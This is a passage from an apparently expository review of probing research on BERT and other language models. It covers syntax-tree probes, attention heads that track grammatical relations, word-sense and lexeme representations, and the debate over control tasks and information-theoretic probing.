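The chain uses no linguistic information but gets almost half the links right, because many English words depend on a neighbour. In the five-word example, it would get two of the four links right. The untrained recurrent layer is a better comparison for BERT. BERT-base scores 20 points higher, so most of this lead should come from pretraining, though the two networks also differ in architecture.

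The tree takes up little of the vector space. Raising k above 64 or 128 did not improve UUAS further, although the vectors have 768 or 1,024 dimensions.

A small linear model can extract more syntax than these scores show. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compares the structural probe with a conventional parser that has the same small set of parameters. The parser had a higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, and in English it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe tests a stricter hypothesis, since it has to get the distance between every pair of words right, while the parser only has to find the links.

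A later probe also recovers the direction and type of each link. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, trained a Polar Probe, which keeps the distance objective and adds one for angles. After projection, each link is an arrow between the two linked words. Training pushes the cosine of the angle between two arrows towards 1 if the links have the same type and towards 0 if they don't, so subject links point roughly one way and object links another. The Polar Probe scored nearly twice as high as the structural probe on their measure of syntactic recovery.

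However, across the 32 models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, UUAS did not predict how often a model scored the grammatical sentence of a minimal pair higher than the ungrammatical one.

### Attention heads that match grammatical relations

Attention weights offer a more direct view because they require no trained probe. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each of BERT-base's 144 heads as a simple parser. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction of the syntactically linked word. They tried both directions, from the dependent to the word it depends on and the reverse.

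Many relations are easy to guess from position alone. For example, a determiner often comes right before its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed offset, using the best offset for each relation. The table shows the best head for selected relations. "8-10" means head 10 in layer 8.

| Relation | Example | Head | Accuracy (%) | Fixed offset (%) |
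|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | "the" and "dog" in "the dog" | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | "feed" and "dogs" in "feed the dogs" | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | "was" and "sold" in "was sold" | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive | "her" and "card" in "her card" | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | "near" and "gate" in "near the gate" | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject | "dog" and "barks" in "the dog barks" | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
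| Clause as object | "think" and "left" in "I think she left" | 8-1 | 48.8 | 12.4 |
| Adjective | "old" and "dog" in "old dog" | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun modifying a noun | "film" and "review" in "film review" | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations | | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

A head's high accuracy proves little on its own, because a fixed-offset rule can score nearly as well. One head links particles to their verbs, as in "give up", with 99.1% accuracy, but the rule reaches 91.4%. The object head is more impressive, because the distance between a verb and its object varies and the rule is right only 40% of the time. For subjects, which matter most for working out who did what, the head beats the rule by only 13 points.

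Head 5-4 also tracks coreference. For a phrase that refers back to something, such as a pronoun, it gave the most weight to a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Picking the nearest mention with the same main word scored 52%, and a small rule-based system scored 69%.

### Why no single head holds a tree

The best head for syntax as a whole is only 8 points better than its baseline, because the heads specialise in different links. In "The dog I feed barks", head 8-11 suits the link from "The" to "dog", and head 8-2 suits the subject links from "dog" to "barks" and from "I" to "feed". The link between "dog" and "feed" would need a third head.

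Each word's attention weights must sum to one, so a specialised head must also put the attention of words outside its relation somewhere. In the object head, most words that aren't nouns give their weight to the separator token. Over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to that token, and Clark and colleagues found that small changes in this attention barely affect BERT's word predictions. They suggest that attending to the separator lets a head do nothing when its relation doesn't apply to a word.

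Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, looked for a head that encodes a whole tree. They used BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and a different treebank. For single relations, their results resembled those of Clark and colleagues. The best head found 86.4% of object links and 60.7% of subject links, compared with 40.5% and 40.4% for the most common offset. For adjectives, the best head led by only about 5 points.

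To get full trees, Htut and colleagues computed the maximum spanning tree of a single head's attention weights, which is the tree with the largest total weight. They gave the algorithm the correct root, which their baseline, a simple right-branching tree, did not have. The best trees from each layer were usually better than the baseline, but not by much. Fine-tuning BERT-large on MNLI did not change this overall pattern, although accuracy on adverbial clauses, as in "she left because it rained", rose from 26.6% to 34.5%.

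The attention weights contain much more syntax when a probe combines the heads. Clark and colleagues trained one to estimate the probability that word j depends on word i:

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σₖ (wₖ αᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ αᵏⱼᵢ) ),

where αᵏᵢⱼ is the weight that head k gives from word i to word j, and the probe learns only wₖ and uₖ, two numbers per head. This probe found the right governing word 61% of the time. Accuracy rose to 77% when the importance of each head could also vary with the two words, which the probe received as GloVe vectors, an older type of word vector without context. With attention from a BERT whose upper weights were random, the same probe reached 30%. A small network with GloVe vectors and word distances, but no attention, reached 58%. So the attention weights add about 19 points to what word identity and position already provide.

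The model may not need these heads, though. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, forced four subject–verb heads in GPT-2 to attend to the wrong noun, and the model's predictions still favoured the true subject on average.

### Testing the probes on nonsense words

A probe can find some syntactic links from word meaning alone. In "The dog I feed barks", for example, "dog" and "barks" are related in meaning, and a probe trained on ordinary sentences could learn that such words tend to be close in the tree.

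To test this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced words in a treebank's test sentences with invented ones, in the spirit of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Each invented word kept the original's part of speech and ending. The five-word example might become "The prag I vim flobs", which has the same tree but gives no information about what prags usually do. They kept function words such as "the" and any word for which they had no suitable replacement.

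They trained two kinds of probe, the structural probe and the perceptron probe, on BERT-large, GPT-2 and RoBERTa representations of normal sentences, then tested them on both versions. The perceptron probe learns the same kind of distance function as the structural probe, but is trained to produce correct trees rather than accurate distances.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceptron probe, average of three models | 15.4 points lower UUAS on nonsense sentences |
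| Perceptron probe, BERT on nonsense sentences | 20.4 points above word vectors with position information |
| Structural probe, BERT's lead over the baseline | Fell from 0.078 to 0.037, or by 53% |
| Structural probe, RoBERTa's lead over the baseline | Fell from 0.074 to 0.017, or by 77% |
| Structural probe, GPT-2 on nonsense sentences | 0.580, compared with 0.584 for a chain of neighbours |

The structural-probe figures are distance correlations. The baseline for BERT and RoBERTa ignores the words and gives all sentences of the same length the same tree, built from the most common links in the training data. It does surprisingly well, partly because there are few possible trees when links have no direction or label. As Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out, five words allow only 5³ = 125 such trees. Each contains four of the ten possible pairs, so a randomly chosen tree would get 40% of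 the links right on average. With directions and 36 types of link, five words allow more than a billion trees.

BERT still shows a substantial amount of syntax in this test, since its 20.4-point lead can't come from the meanings of the words that were swapped out. But on the structural probe, the swap removes about half of BERT's original lead, so scores on ordinary text overstate how much purely syntactic information the probe finds.

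The drop may also exaggerate BERT's reliance on meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell note that the probes never saw invented words in training, so the probes may be at fault rather than BERT. BERT's tokenizer is also likely to split an invented word into several fragments, and their probes used only the first fragment's vector, which may represent the word's ending poorly. Training probes on nonsense sentences would have been a fairer test, but they had too few invented words to do this.

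### Closeness, depth and distracting nouns

The invented distances in the worked example led to a wrong link between two neighbouring words, a mistake that real probes often make. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural and Polar Probes on BERT-large and two 7-billion-parameter text-generating models, Llama 2 and Mistral. They tested the probes on 80,000 sentences built from templates so that they could change one property at a time.

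One test varied only the distance between subject and verb by adding adverbs between them, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The grammatical link stayed the same, yet at a distance of three words, the share of subject–verb links that the probes recovered was already about 40 percentage points lower.

Depth in the tree also affected the probes' accuracy. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", "fox" and "protects" are adjacent but deep in the tree. Accuracy on such innermost pairs fell as the nesting increased, although the words stayed the same distance apart. But distance had a larger effect than depth, since within a single nested sentence the probes did better on the inner pairs than on the outer ones, whose subject and verb are further apart.

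Even one prepositional phrase often caused the Polar Probe to misparse a sentence. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". A tree has a fixed number of links, so the extra one displaced a correct one, typically between the preposition and its noun. The probe's analyses were wrong more often than right, though this error was somewhat less common with BERT-large. The probe did better when the two nouns differed in number, as they do here, than when both matched the verb. The vectors therefore seem to carry agreement information that helps to identify the subject, but the closeness of another noun to the verb often outweighs it.

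How predictable a word was from its context made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues inferred that probes should handle nonsensical sentences better than long or deep links. This is hard to reconcile with the 15-point drop on nonsense words. One difference is that an unexpected word still has a learned meaning in the model, while an invented word has none. The probes were also trained mostly on short links, which may partly explain their weakness on long ones. They still found far more links than either the unprojected vectors or a baseline that uses only word distance.

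Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained structural probes on BERT-base and scored 42 grammatical relations separately to measure how these factors affect different types of link. Passive auxiliaries and fixed expressions were among the easiest to recover. Adverbial clauses were among the hardest, even though they were about as common in the test data as passive auxiliaries, so frequency doesn't explain the gap.

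Three properties of a relation accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy was lower when the related words were further apart on average, and higher when that distance varied more, because more variation meant more short links. Accuracy was also lower when the governing words had more diverse meanings. This diversity should not matter if BERT represented each relation as an abstract rule. The pattern also appeared in four other models, including ModernBERT and the much larger GPT-J.

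### The order in which parts of the tree appear

A syntax tree has small phrases, such as "a major stir", and an overall frame that joins the main verb to its subject and object. *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes a method for finding which appears first in BERT's layers. It applies the cumulative scoring of Tenney, Das and Pavlick to structural probes, with separate UUAS scores for the frame and each phrase. It uses these scores to calculate the expected layer for each part.

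In "The concert caused a major stir", the frame consists of the links concert–caused and caused–stir. The links inside the phrases are The–concert, a–stir and major–stir. Across 5,000 single-clause test sentences from Wikipedia, the frame had a higher expected layer than the phrases in all four sentence patterns, for both BERT-base and BERT-large. The paper calls this a bottom-up derivation. In GPT-2, the phrases and the frame had similar expected layers.

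This evidence has the same weakness as the pipeline result, because the expected layer can make gains spread evenly across layers look as if they come late. Links in the frame also tend to be longer than links inside a phrase, and Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers recover long links better. BERT may therefore build short links before long ones, regardless of their place in the tree.

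The paper also compares this timing with BERT's grammatical choices. In 1,000 minimal pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid/avoids spicy dishes", BERT-base gave the grammatical sentence the higher score 984 times and BERT-large 983 times. When BERT-base failed, the frame tended to appear earlier than usual, while in BERT-large's failures it appeared later. The paper infers that there is a best time to assemble the frame. This hypothesis needs testing on more errors, because the models failed only 16 and 17 times and showed opposite patterns.

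## What the vectors hold about words: identity, inflection and sense

Syntax probes are less accurate on invented words, so they partly detect information about the words themselves. In BERT, a word's general meaning is easiest to recover from the lower layers, and its sense in a particular sentence from the upper layers. Its inflection is easy to recover at every layer, but its identity becomes harder to recover at higher layers.

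### One word, many vectors

The word "bank" enters BERT's first layer with nearly the same vector in "She paid the cheque into the bank" and "They walked along the bank of the river". The two vectors then move apart as each layer adds information from words such as "cheque" and "river".

Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, tested whether the distance between such vectors separates a word's senses. They ran sentences through BERT-large and joined each word's vectors from the last four layers. In their training set, annotators had marked each occurrence of a word such as "bank" with a sense from the dictionary database WordNet. To label a new "bank", their program found the training occurrence with the most similar vector and copied its sense. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.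 The method trains no classifier, so it can succeed only if the pretrained vectors already group by sense.

The table gives F1 scores. The "most frequent sense" baseline assigns a word the same sense in every sentence. The best BERT setting chooses a sense by a vote among several neighbours and, for the SemEval sets, considers only neighbours with the same part of speech.

| Test set | Most frequent sense | ELMo, nearest neighbour | BERT, nearest neighbour | BERT, best setting | Best other system |
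|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SensEval-2 | 54.8 | 67.6 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 66.9 |
| SensEval-3 | 59.0 | 70.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 | 73.4 |
| SemEval-2007, coarse senses | 70.9 | 79.1 | 81.1 | 85.3 | 90.6 |
| SemEval-2007, fine senses | 48.4 | 52.6 | 59.8 | 63.2 | 71.4 |

BERT set new records on the two SensEval sets but scored well below the best system on SemEval, probably because it had fewer labelled examples there. The SensEval training sets have about 11 and 33 examples per word sense, while the general collections that Wiedemann and colleagues used for SemEval have five to seven. The vectors are probably not the cause, because the best SemEval system also used BERT's vectors, as input to a trained neural network.

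In plots of six senses of "bank", BERT's vectors formed clear clusters for some senses. ELMo's vectors separated the main senses only slightly, and those from Flair, another recurrent model, were scattered across the plot. In one error, the nearest neighbour of a marine's order to get down behind a "grass bank" was a sentence about guns along a "river bank". WordNet distinguishes a ridge of earth from sloping land, but the shared military setting outweighed that distinction. In another case, the annotators had marked a company's "prime land bank" as a financial institution, while the program labelled it "supply or stock". This counted as a mistake, although the program's label looks like the better reading.

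### The geometry of word senses

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, found similar clusters in BERT-base. They plotted the vectors for "die" from Wikipedia sentences, and three of its meanings formed well-separated groups. Within one group, the vectors were ordered by the number of people dying.

For a numerical test, they averaged the vectors of each sense in the training data and assigned each new occurrence of a word the sense whose average was closest to its vector. This method scored an F1 of 71.1, compared with 70.1 for ELMo and 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense. Accuracy rose with each layer, so sense was easiest to identify from the top layer.

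Coenen and colleagues then looked for a smaller space that holds the sense information. As in the structural probe, they trained a matrix to project the vectors, this time to make occurrences with the same sense more similar than occurrences with different senses. Accuracy was 71.3% with all 768 dimensions and 71.2% with 128. A random projection to 128 dimensions scored 69.6%, which weakens the evidence for a special sense subspace. The trained matrix had a clearer advantage at 32 dimensions, with 68.0% against 64.6%. It also seemed to rely on largely different directions from Hewitt and Manning's syntax matrix, which would explain how one vector can hold both kinds of information.

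A word's vector can also absorb context that has no bearing on its sense. Coenen and colleagues took about 25,000 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". The word's final vector was closer to the average for the wrong sense than to the average for the right one 2.4% of the time in the separate sentences and 8.2% of the time in the joined ones. Joining on a random sentence had no such effect, so the increase came from the other use of the word, not the extra length. Attention has no built-in barrier between the two clauses, even though a human reader would treat them as unrelated.

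Rogers and colleagues cite a study by Mickus and colleagues in which a word's vector depended on the position of its sentence in the input, probably as a side effect of next-sentence prediction.

### How far the vectors depend on context

Clusters might suggest that BERT stores a few vectors for each word, one per sense, and picks among them. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, tested this idea on BERT-base, ELMo and GPT-2. If a word occurs in n contexts and has the vectors v₁, …, vₙ at some layer, its self-similarity there is the average cosine over all pairs:

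SelfSim(w) = (1 / (n² − n)) Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(vⱼ, vₖ).

A value of 1 means that context makes no difference to the vector's direction. Lower values mean that it matters more.

The raw score is misleading because the vectors in a layer tend to point in similar directions, within a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. A self-similarity of 0.95 would normally suggest that context hardly matters, but if two random words had an average similarity of 0.99, the occurrences of one word would be less alike than unrelated words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average similarity of random words at each layer from the raw score.

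After this correction, self-similarity was lower in the higher layers of all three models. In BERT, words in the same sentence also became less similar to each other in higher layers, though they remained more alike than random words. So BERT gives each word its own context-dependent vector rather than simply blending the sentence into one shared vector.

Some of the lowest self-similarity scores belonged to words such as "the", "of" and "to", which have few senses but occur in very varied contexts. This is hard to explain if each word has a fixed list of sense vectors. How much a word's vectors vary seems to depend more on the variety of its contexts than on its number of senses, and sense clusters are best seen as dense regions in a continuous spread.

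Ethayarajh also reported that the best single direction accounts for less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors, and concluded that a static vector, one that is the same in every context, would be a poor replacement. This figure probably describes variation around a word's average vector. Without subtracting that average, the best direction's share for vectors of equal length couldn't be smaller than their average cosine, which in GPT-2 is about 0.6 even for random words. If so, the result means that no single direction dominates the changes from context to context, but a word's vectors may still have much in common.

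### Recovering a word's general meaning

Ethayarajh reduced each word's vectors at a given layer to one static vector that captures what they have in common, and tested it on nine standard benchmarks of word similarity, analogy and categorisation. The static vectors from BERT's first layer beat both GloVe and fastText, which are also static vectors, on six of the nine. Those from the top layers did worse on most of the benchmarks.

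In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) studied this type-level meaning, the meaning a word has across all its uses, in English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish. For each of the 100,000 most frequent words in a language, they ran a BERT model for that language on up to 100 sentences containing the word and averaged the word's vectors, which cancels much of what is specific to one sentence. Ten sentences worked almost as well as 100, and both worked better than giving BERT the word alone.

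The table shows scores for single layers. Similarity is the correlation with human ratings of word pairs, and analogy is the share of questions such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" answered correctly. Translation measures how high the right German word ranks among the candidates for an English one, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Task | Layer 0 | Best layer | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
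|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English word similarity | 0.503 | 0.513 (layer 1) | 0.459 | 0.361 | 0.390 |
| English analogies | 0.220 | 0.293 (layers 2 and 4) | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.229 |
| English–German translation | 0.310 | 0.400 (layer 3) | 0.373 | 0.272 | 0.287 |

For every task and language for which Vulić and colleagues listed single-layer scores, the best layer was between 1 and 5. But no single layer matched the best average over several layers, so the information is spread across the lower part of the network. The mean translation score was 0.432 when they averaged the bottom six layers and 0.230 when they averaged the top six. Including the vectors of the CLS and separator tokens in a word's average made the results worse.

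At their best, these vectors beat fastText on analogies, on predicting relations such as synonymy, and on word similarity in English, Finnish and Chinese. FastText was better overall for translation and for searching documents in another language. Multilingual BERT, trained on 104 languages at once, did much worse than the single-language models.

These results fit with the word-sense studies. Telling the two senses of "bank" apart requires information from the sentence, which accumulates with depth. Similarity ratings for pairs like "bank" and "lender" depend on a word's general meaning, which is easier to isolate in earlier layers, before so much context has been mixed in.

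### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, asked whether newer models follow the same pattern. They probed 25 models, from BERT-base to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in the same six languages, but with French instead of Finnish. They used the probes to predict a word's lexeme (the dictionary word behind the form, shared by "walk" and "walked") and its inflection (shared by "walked" and "jumped").

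At every layer, Li and Subramani trained a linear probe and a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The linear probe is a matrix W with an exact solution,

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where the rows of X are word vectors, Y marks the correct labels, I is the identity matrix, and λ = 0.01 discourages large weights. For a word that the tokenizer had split, they used the vector of its last piece. They also computed selectivity, here a probe's accuracy minus its accuracy when each word form has a random label.

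The table gives percentages for English at five depths, from the input vectors (0%) to the top layer (100%). The probes are linear unless marked otherwise.

| Model and measure | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| BERT-base, lexeme | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| BERT-base, lexeme, non-linear probe | 90.6 | 88.8 | 80.8 | 71.9 | 62.9 |
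| BERT-base, inflection selectivity | 34.8 | 48.6 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| BERT-base, lexeme selectivity | 9.4 | 13.2 | 13.4 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, lexeme | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, lexeme | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lexeme | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

**Inflection.** Linear probes identified inflection with about 90% accuracy or more at all five depths in every English model. Context adds little because a word's form usually shows its inflection, and probes on the input vectors already reached 93%. Rare categories are harder. Averaged over BERT-base's layers, accuracy was 98% for plurals but 76% for superlatives. In the other languages, accuracy was mostly above 90%, except in Turkish, where it was usually between 80% and 90%.

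**Word identity.** Probes identified lexemes less accurately in deeper layers, and the drop was sharpest in the encoders BERT and DeBERTa. The non-linear probe recovered more than the linear one throughout BERT-base, so some of the information changes form rather than disappearing. Large text generators kept more of the information, and the decline in Llama 3.1 was uneven. In some languages accuracy rose before it fell. For Russian words in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it rose from 32% at the input to 90% a quarter of the way through the layers. The probe read only a word's last piece, so the early layers probably had to combine the pieces first. For Turkish, the paper's text reports a fall to 25%, but in its tables the linear probes score between 61% and 80% at the top layer.

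Li and Subramani describe lexeme selectivity as close to zero and infer that surface correlations explain most of the high accuracy in the early layers. But their control task makes a low score almost inevitable. The English data contain 11,720 word forms and 7,848 lexemes, so a probe that merely recognises each form can do well on both the real and the random labels. In Chinese, where forms and lexemes are nearly equal in number (11,237 and 11,184), linear selectivity is almost exactly zero. In Russian, which has almost three forms per lexeme, linear selectivity reaches 22 points. Turkish has a similar ratio but mostly scores near zero, so the ratio doesn't fully explain the scores. Low selectivity here is weak evidence that the vectors group "walk" with "walked" and no evidence that they lack word identity.

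In BERT-base, the selectivity of inflection rises from 35 to 61 points, mainly because accuracy on the random labels falls from about 59% to 34%. Accuracy on inflection itself hardly changes. Predicting the random labels depends on recognising individual words, so the rise in selectivity mostly reflects weaker information about word identity.

Li and Subramani caution that part of the gap between lexeme and inflection accuracy may arise because lexemes are harder to predict. Their English data has thousands of lexemes but only eight inflection categories, and most errors involve rare labels. This can't fully explain why lexeme accuracy declines across a model's layers, because the number of lexemes is the same at every layer. However, a probe with thousands of labels may still lose more accuracy when context adds variation to each word's vectors.

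Three further experiments help to interpret these results:

- **Variance.** In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, one direction accounts for over 90% of the variance, yet inflection accuracy there is 97%. Information can be easy to decode while taking up very little of the variation in the vectors.
- **Training.** In two 7-billion-parameter models with saved checkpoints, OLMo 2 and Pythia, inflection was readable almost from the start of pretraining. Lexeme accuracy tended to fall as training went on.
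- **Steering.** Adding the average difference between two inflections to a word's vector nearly always changed the probe's answer. Li and Subramani did not measure the effect on the model's own output, so this doesn't establish that the model uses the information.

### Shared words still matter in the upper layers

Rogers and colleagues cite work by Voita and colleagues in which models trained on masked words lost token identity in the early layers and rebuilt it later. This fits poorly with the continuous decline of token identity in BERT-base.

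In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token from the internal vectors of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and models built to produce text embeddings (one vector for a whole passage). Accuracy was high in the early layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and dropped again near the end.

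They also measured how much shared words affect the similarity of whole sentences. Each test item had an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reused most of the original's words but changed its meaning. A layer passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Failures occurred throughout the models, though less often in the later layers. Embedding models almost always passed when the distractor changed a named entity, but passed much less often when it changed only a colour or swapped who did what to whom.

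Failures were most common in the middle layers, where the probes were least accurate at identifying the token. Shared words can therefore strongly affect a model's vectors even where each word's identity is hard to decode.

### What a top-layer classifier can read

A fine-tuned BERT classifier predicts a label from the final CLS vector, while most of these figures come from the vectors of ordinary words in pretrained models. They still give some idea of what information the top layer contains. Sense and inflection are easy to recover from it. Exact word identity is harder, but a linear probe picks the right lexeme out of thousands about half the time.

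A developer who freezes BERT should therefore use lower layers for the general similarity of words, upper layers for senses in context, or a learned mixture of layers. For tasks about meaning, Rizwan and colleagues found that scores usually peaked in the last few layers, but not consistently in the final one. Full fine-tuning can change what each layer contains.

A classifier can still use lexical shortcuts even though word identity fades in the upper layers. For example, it can detect that a premise and a hypothesis share most of their words without recovering each word from the top layer. The lower layers, where word identity is still clear, can match the words through attention and pass the result upwards. The final CLS vector then needs to carry only a signal that the two sentences overlap, and fine-tuning can strengthen that signal whenever it helps to predict the label.

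## What a successful probe does and does not prove

Most of the evidence so far comes from probes trained on labelled examples. A probe that tags words well may have found part-of-speech information in BERT's vectors, or it may have used the vectors only to recognise each word and learned the tags from its own training data. Since 2019, researchers have developed stricter measures to distinguish these cases. They tested many of these measures on ELMo, so the methods carry over to BERT but the exact figures may not.

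### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every context, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb and "the" as a number. Because the tags are random, the probe has to identify the word from its vector and recall its tag from training. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

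Suppose that two probes each tag 95% of test words correctly. When retrained on random tags, the first scores 60% and the second 92%. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones, which is 35 points for the first probe and 3 for the second. The second probe can memorise a tag for nearly every word, so it could have reached 95% by learning a list of words and their usual tags. The first is much worse at memorising, so its 95% depends more on something that the vectors of nouns, or of verbs, have in common.

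Hewitt and Liang ran this comparison on ELMo's first contextual layer, using 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences of newspaper English:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

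Adding the large hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a point but lowered selectivity by over 20 points. Shrinking the layer to 10 units recovered about half of the lost selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

The less selective probe also made errors that may have little to do with ELMo. It often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined a cue for names with a cue for plurals, which a linear probe is less able to do.

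The same trade-off is milder in BERT-base. On the model's middle layer, Li and Subramani's probe with a hidden layer identified inflection 0.6 points more accurately than their linear probe, but was 14 points less selective.

The most selective probe isn't always the best choice. Hewitt and Liang's control task for dependency links randomly assigned each vocabulary word a fixed rule that attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with a hidden layer found 92.3% of the real links and 93.0% of the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. A simpler probe, which scores word pairs with a single matrix, was more selective but found only 89.0% of the real links. The simpler probe therefore seems to miss some of ELMo's information about syntax trees.

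Low selectivity is also inconclusive, because it shows that a probe could have memorised the answers, not that it did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, draws the same conclusion.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the control task. It gives every word a single tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore a look-up table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. Choosing probes by selectivity favours those that memorise badly, even though people memorise a great deal when they learn a language.

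The control task also assumes that the vectors can't contain the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, because its prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. Its selectivity would have made it the worst probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. A vector that identifies a word also determines the word's random tag, so the vector contains the tag in some sense, though that sense is hard to specify.

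### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues give the question a precise form. If T is a word's tag and R its vector, they argue, a probe should estimate the mutual information between them:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the average uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the English data, H(T) was 3.61 bits. The best probe on multilingual BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the vectors supplied about 3.38 bits. The true figure may be higher, because an imperfect probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty. By this reasoning, researchers should always prefer the most accurate probe, however complex, and there is no longer a distinction between a probe that learns the task and one that finds structure already in the vectors.

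The definition has an awkward consequence. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S and nothing else. By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no computation on S can add information about its tags:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)).

BERT loses no information either, as long as different sentences never produce exactly the same vectors. Someone could then, in principle, recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors must contain as much information as the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild, because two vectors of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly.

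The same argument applies to any layer that keeps sentences distinct, including those of an untrained BERT. A perfect probe would score the same on all of them, and that score would depend on the language rather than the model.

Real probes behave differently. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes on multilingual BERT and on fastText's static vectors for eleven languages. The table shows some of their results, in bits.

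| Task | Language | Initial uncertainty | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | BERT's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech | Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech | Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Dependency label | English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Dependency label | Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

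In theory BERT's gain can't be negative, because a vector that determines the whole sentence also determines the word. Yet for parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, from which a probe can't learn to extract all the information in the vectors. The comparison also favours fastText because it had separate vectors for each language, while a single BERT model covered them all.

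The negative gains show that, in practice, a probe measures how easily it can extract a property, given its design and training data. Pimentel and colleagues recommended that researchers define ease of extraction more rigorously.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem but conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key can use only the original. Similarly, BERT's layers make some properties easier to extract.

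To measure this work, they use a quantity called V-information. The researcher first chooses a family V of allowed probes, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest that any probe f in the family can achieve:

H_V(T | R) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(T | R) ],

and the usable information is H_V(T) − H_V(T | R). If V contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. With a restricted family, computation can increase it. For example, a scheme that gives every sentence its own whole number preserves all the information in the sentence, but a linear probe could do very little with the number.

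A probing result is therefore always relative to a type of probe. The claim that a linear probe can extract part of speech from layer 6 is a substantial one about BERT, but the claim that layer 6 contains part of speech is not, because it is true of almost any network that keeps its inputs distinct.

### Minimum description length

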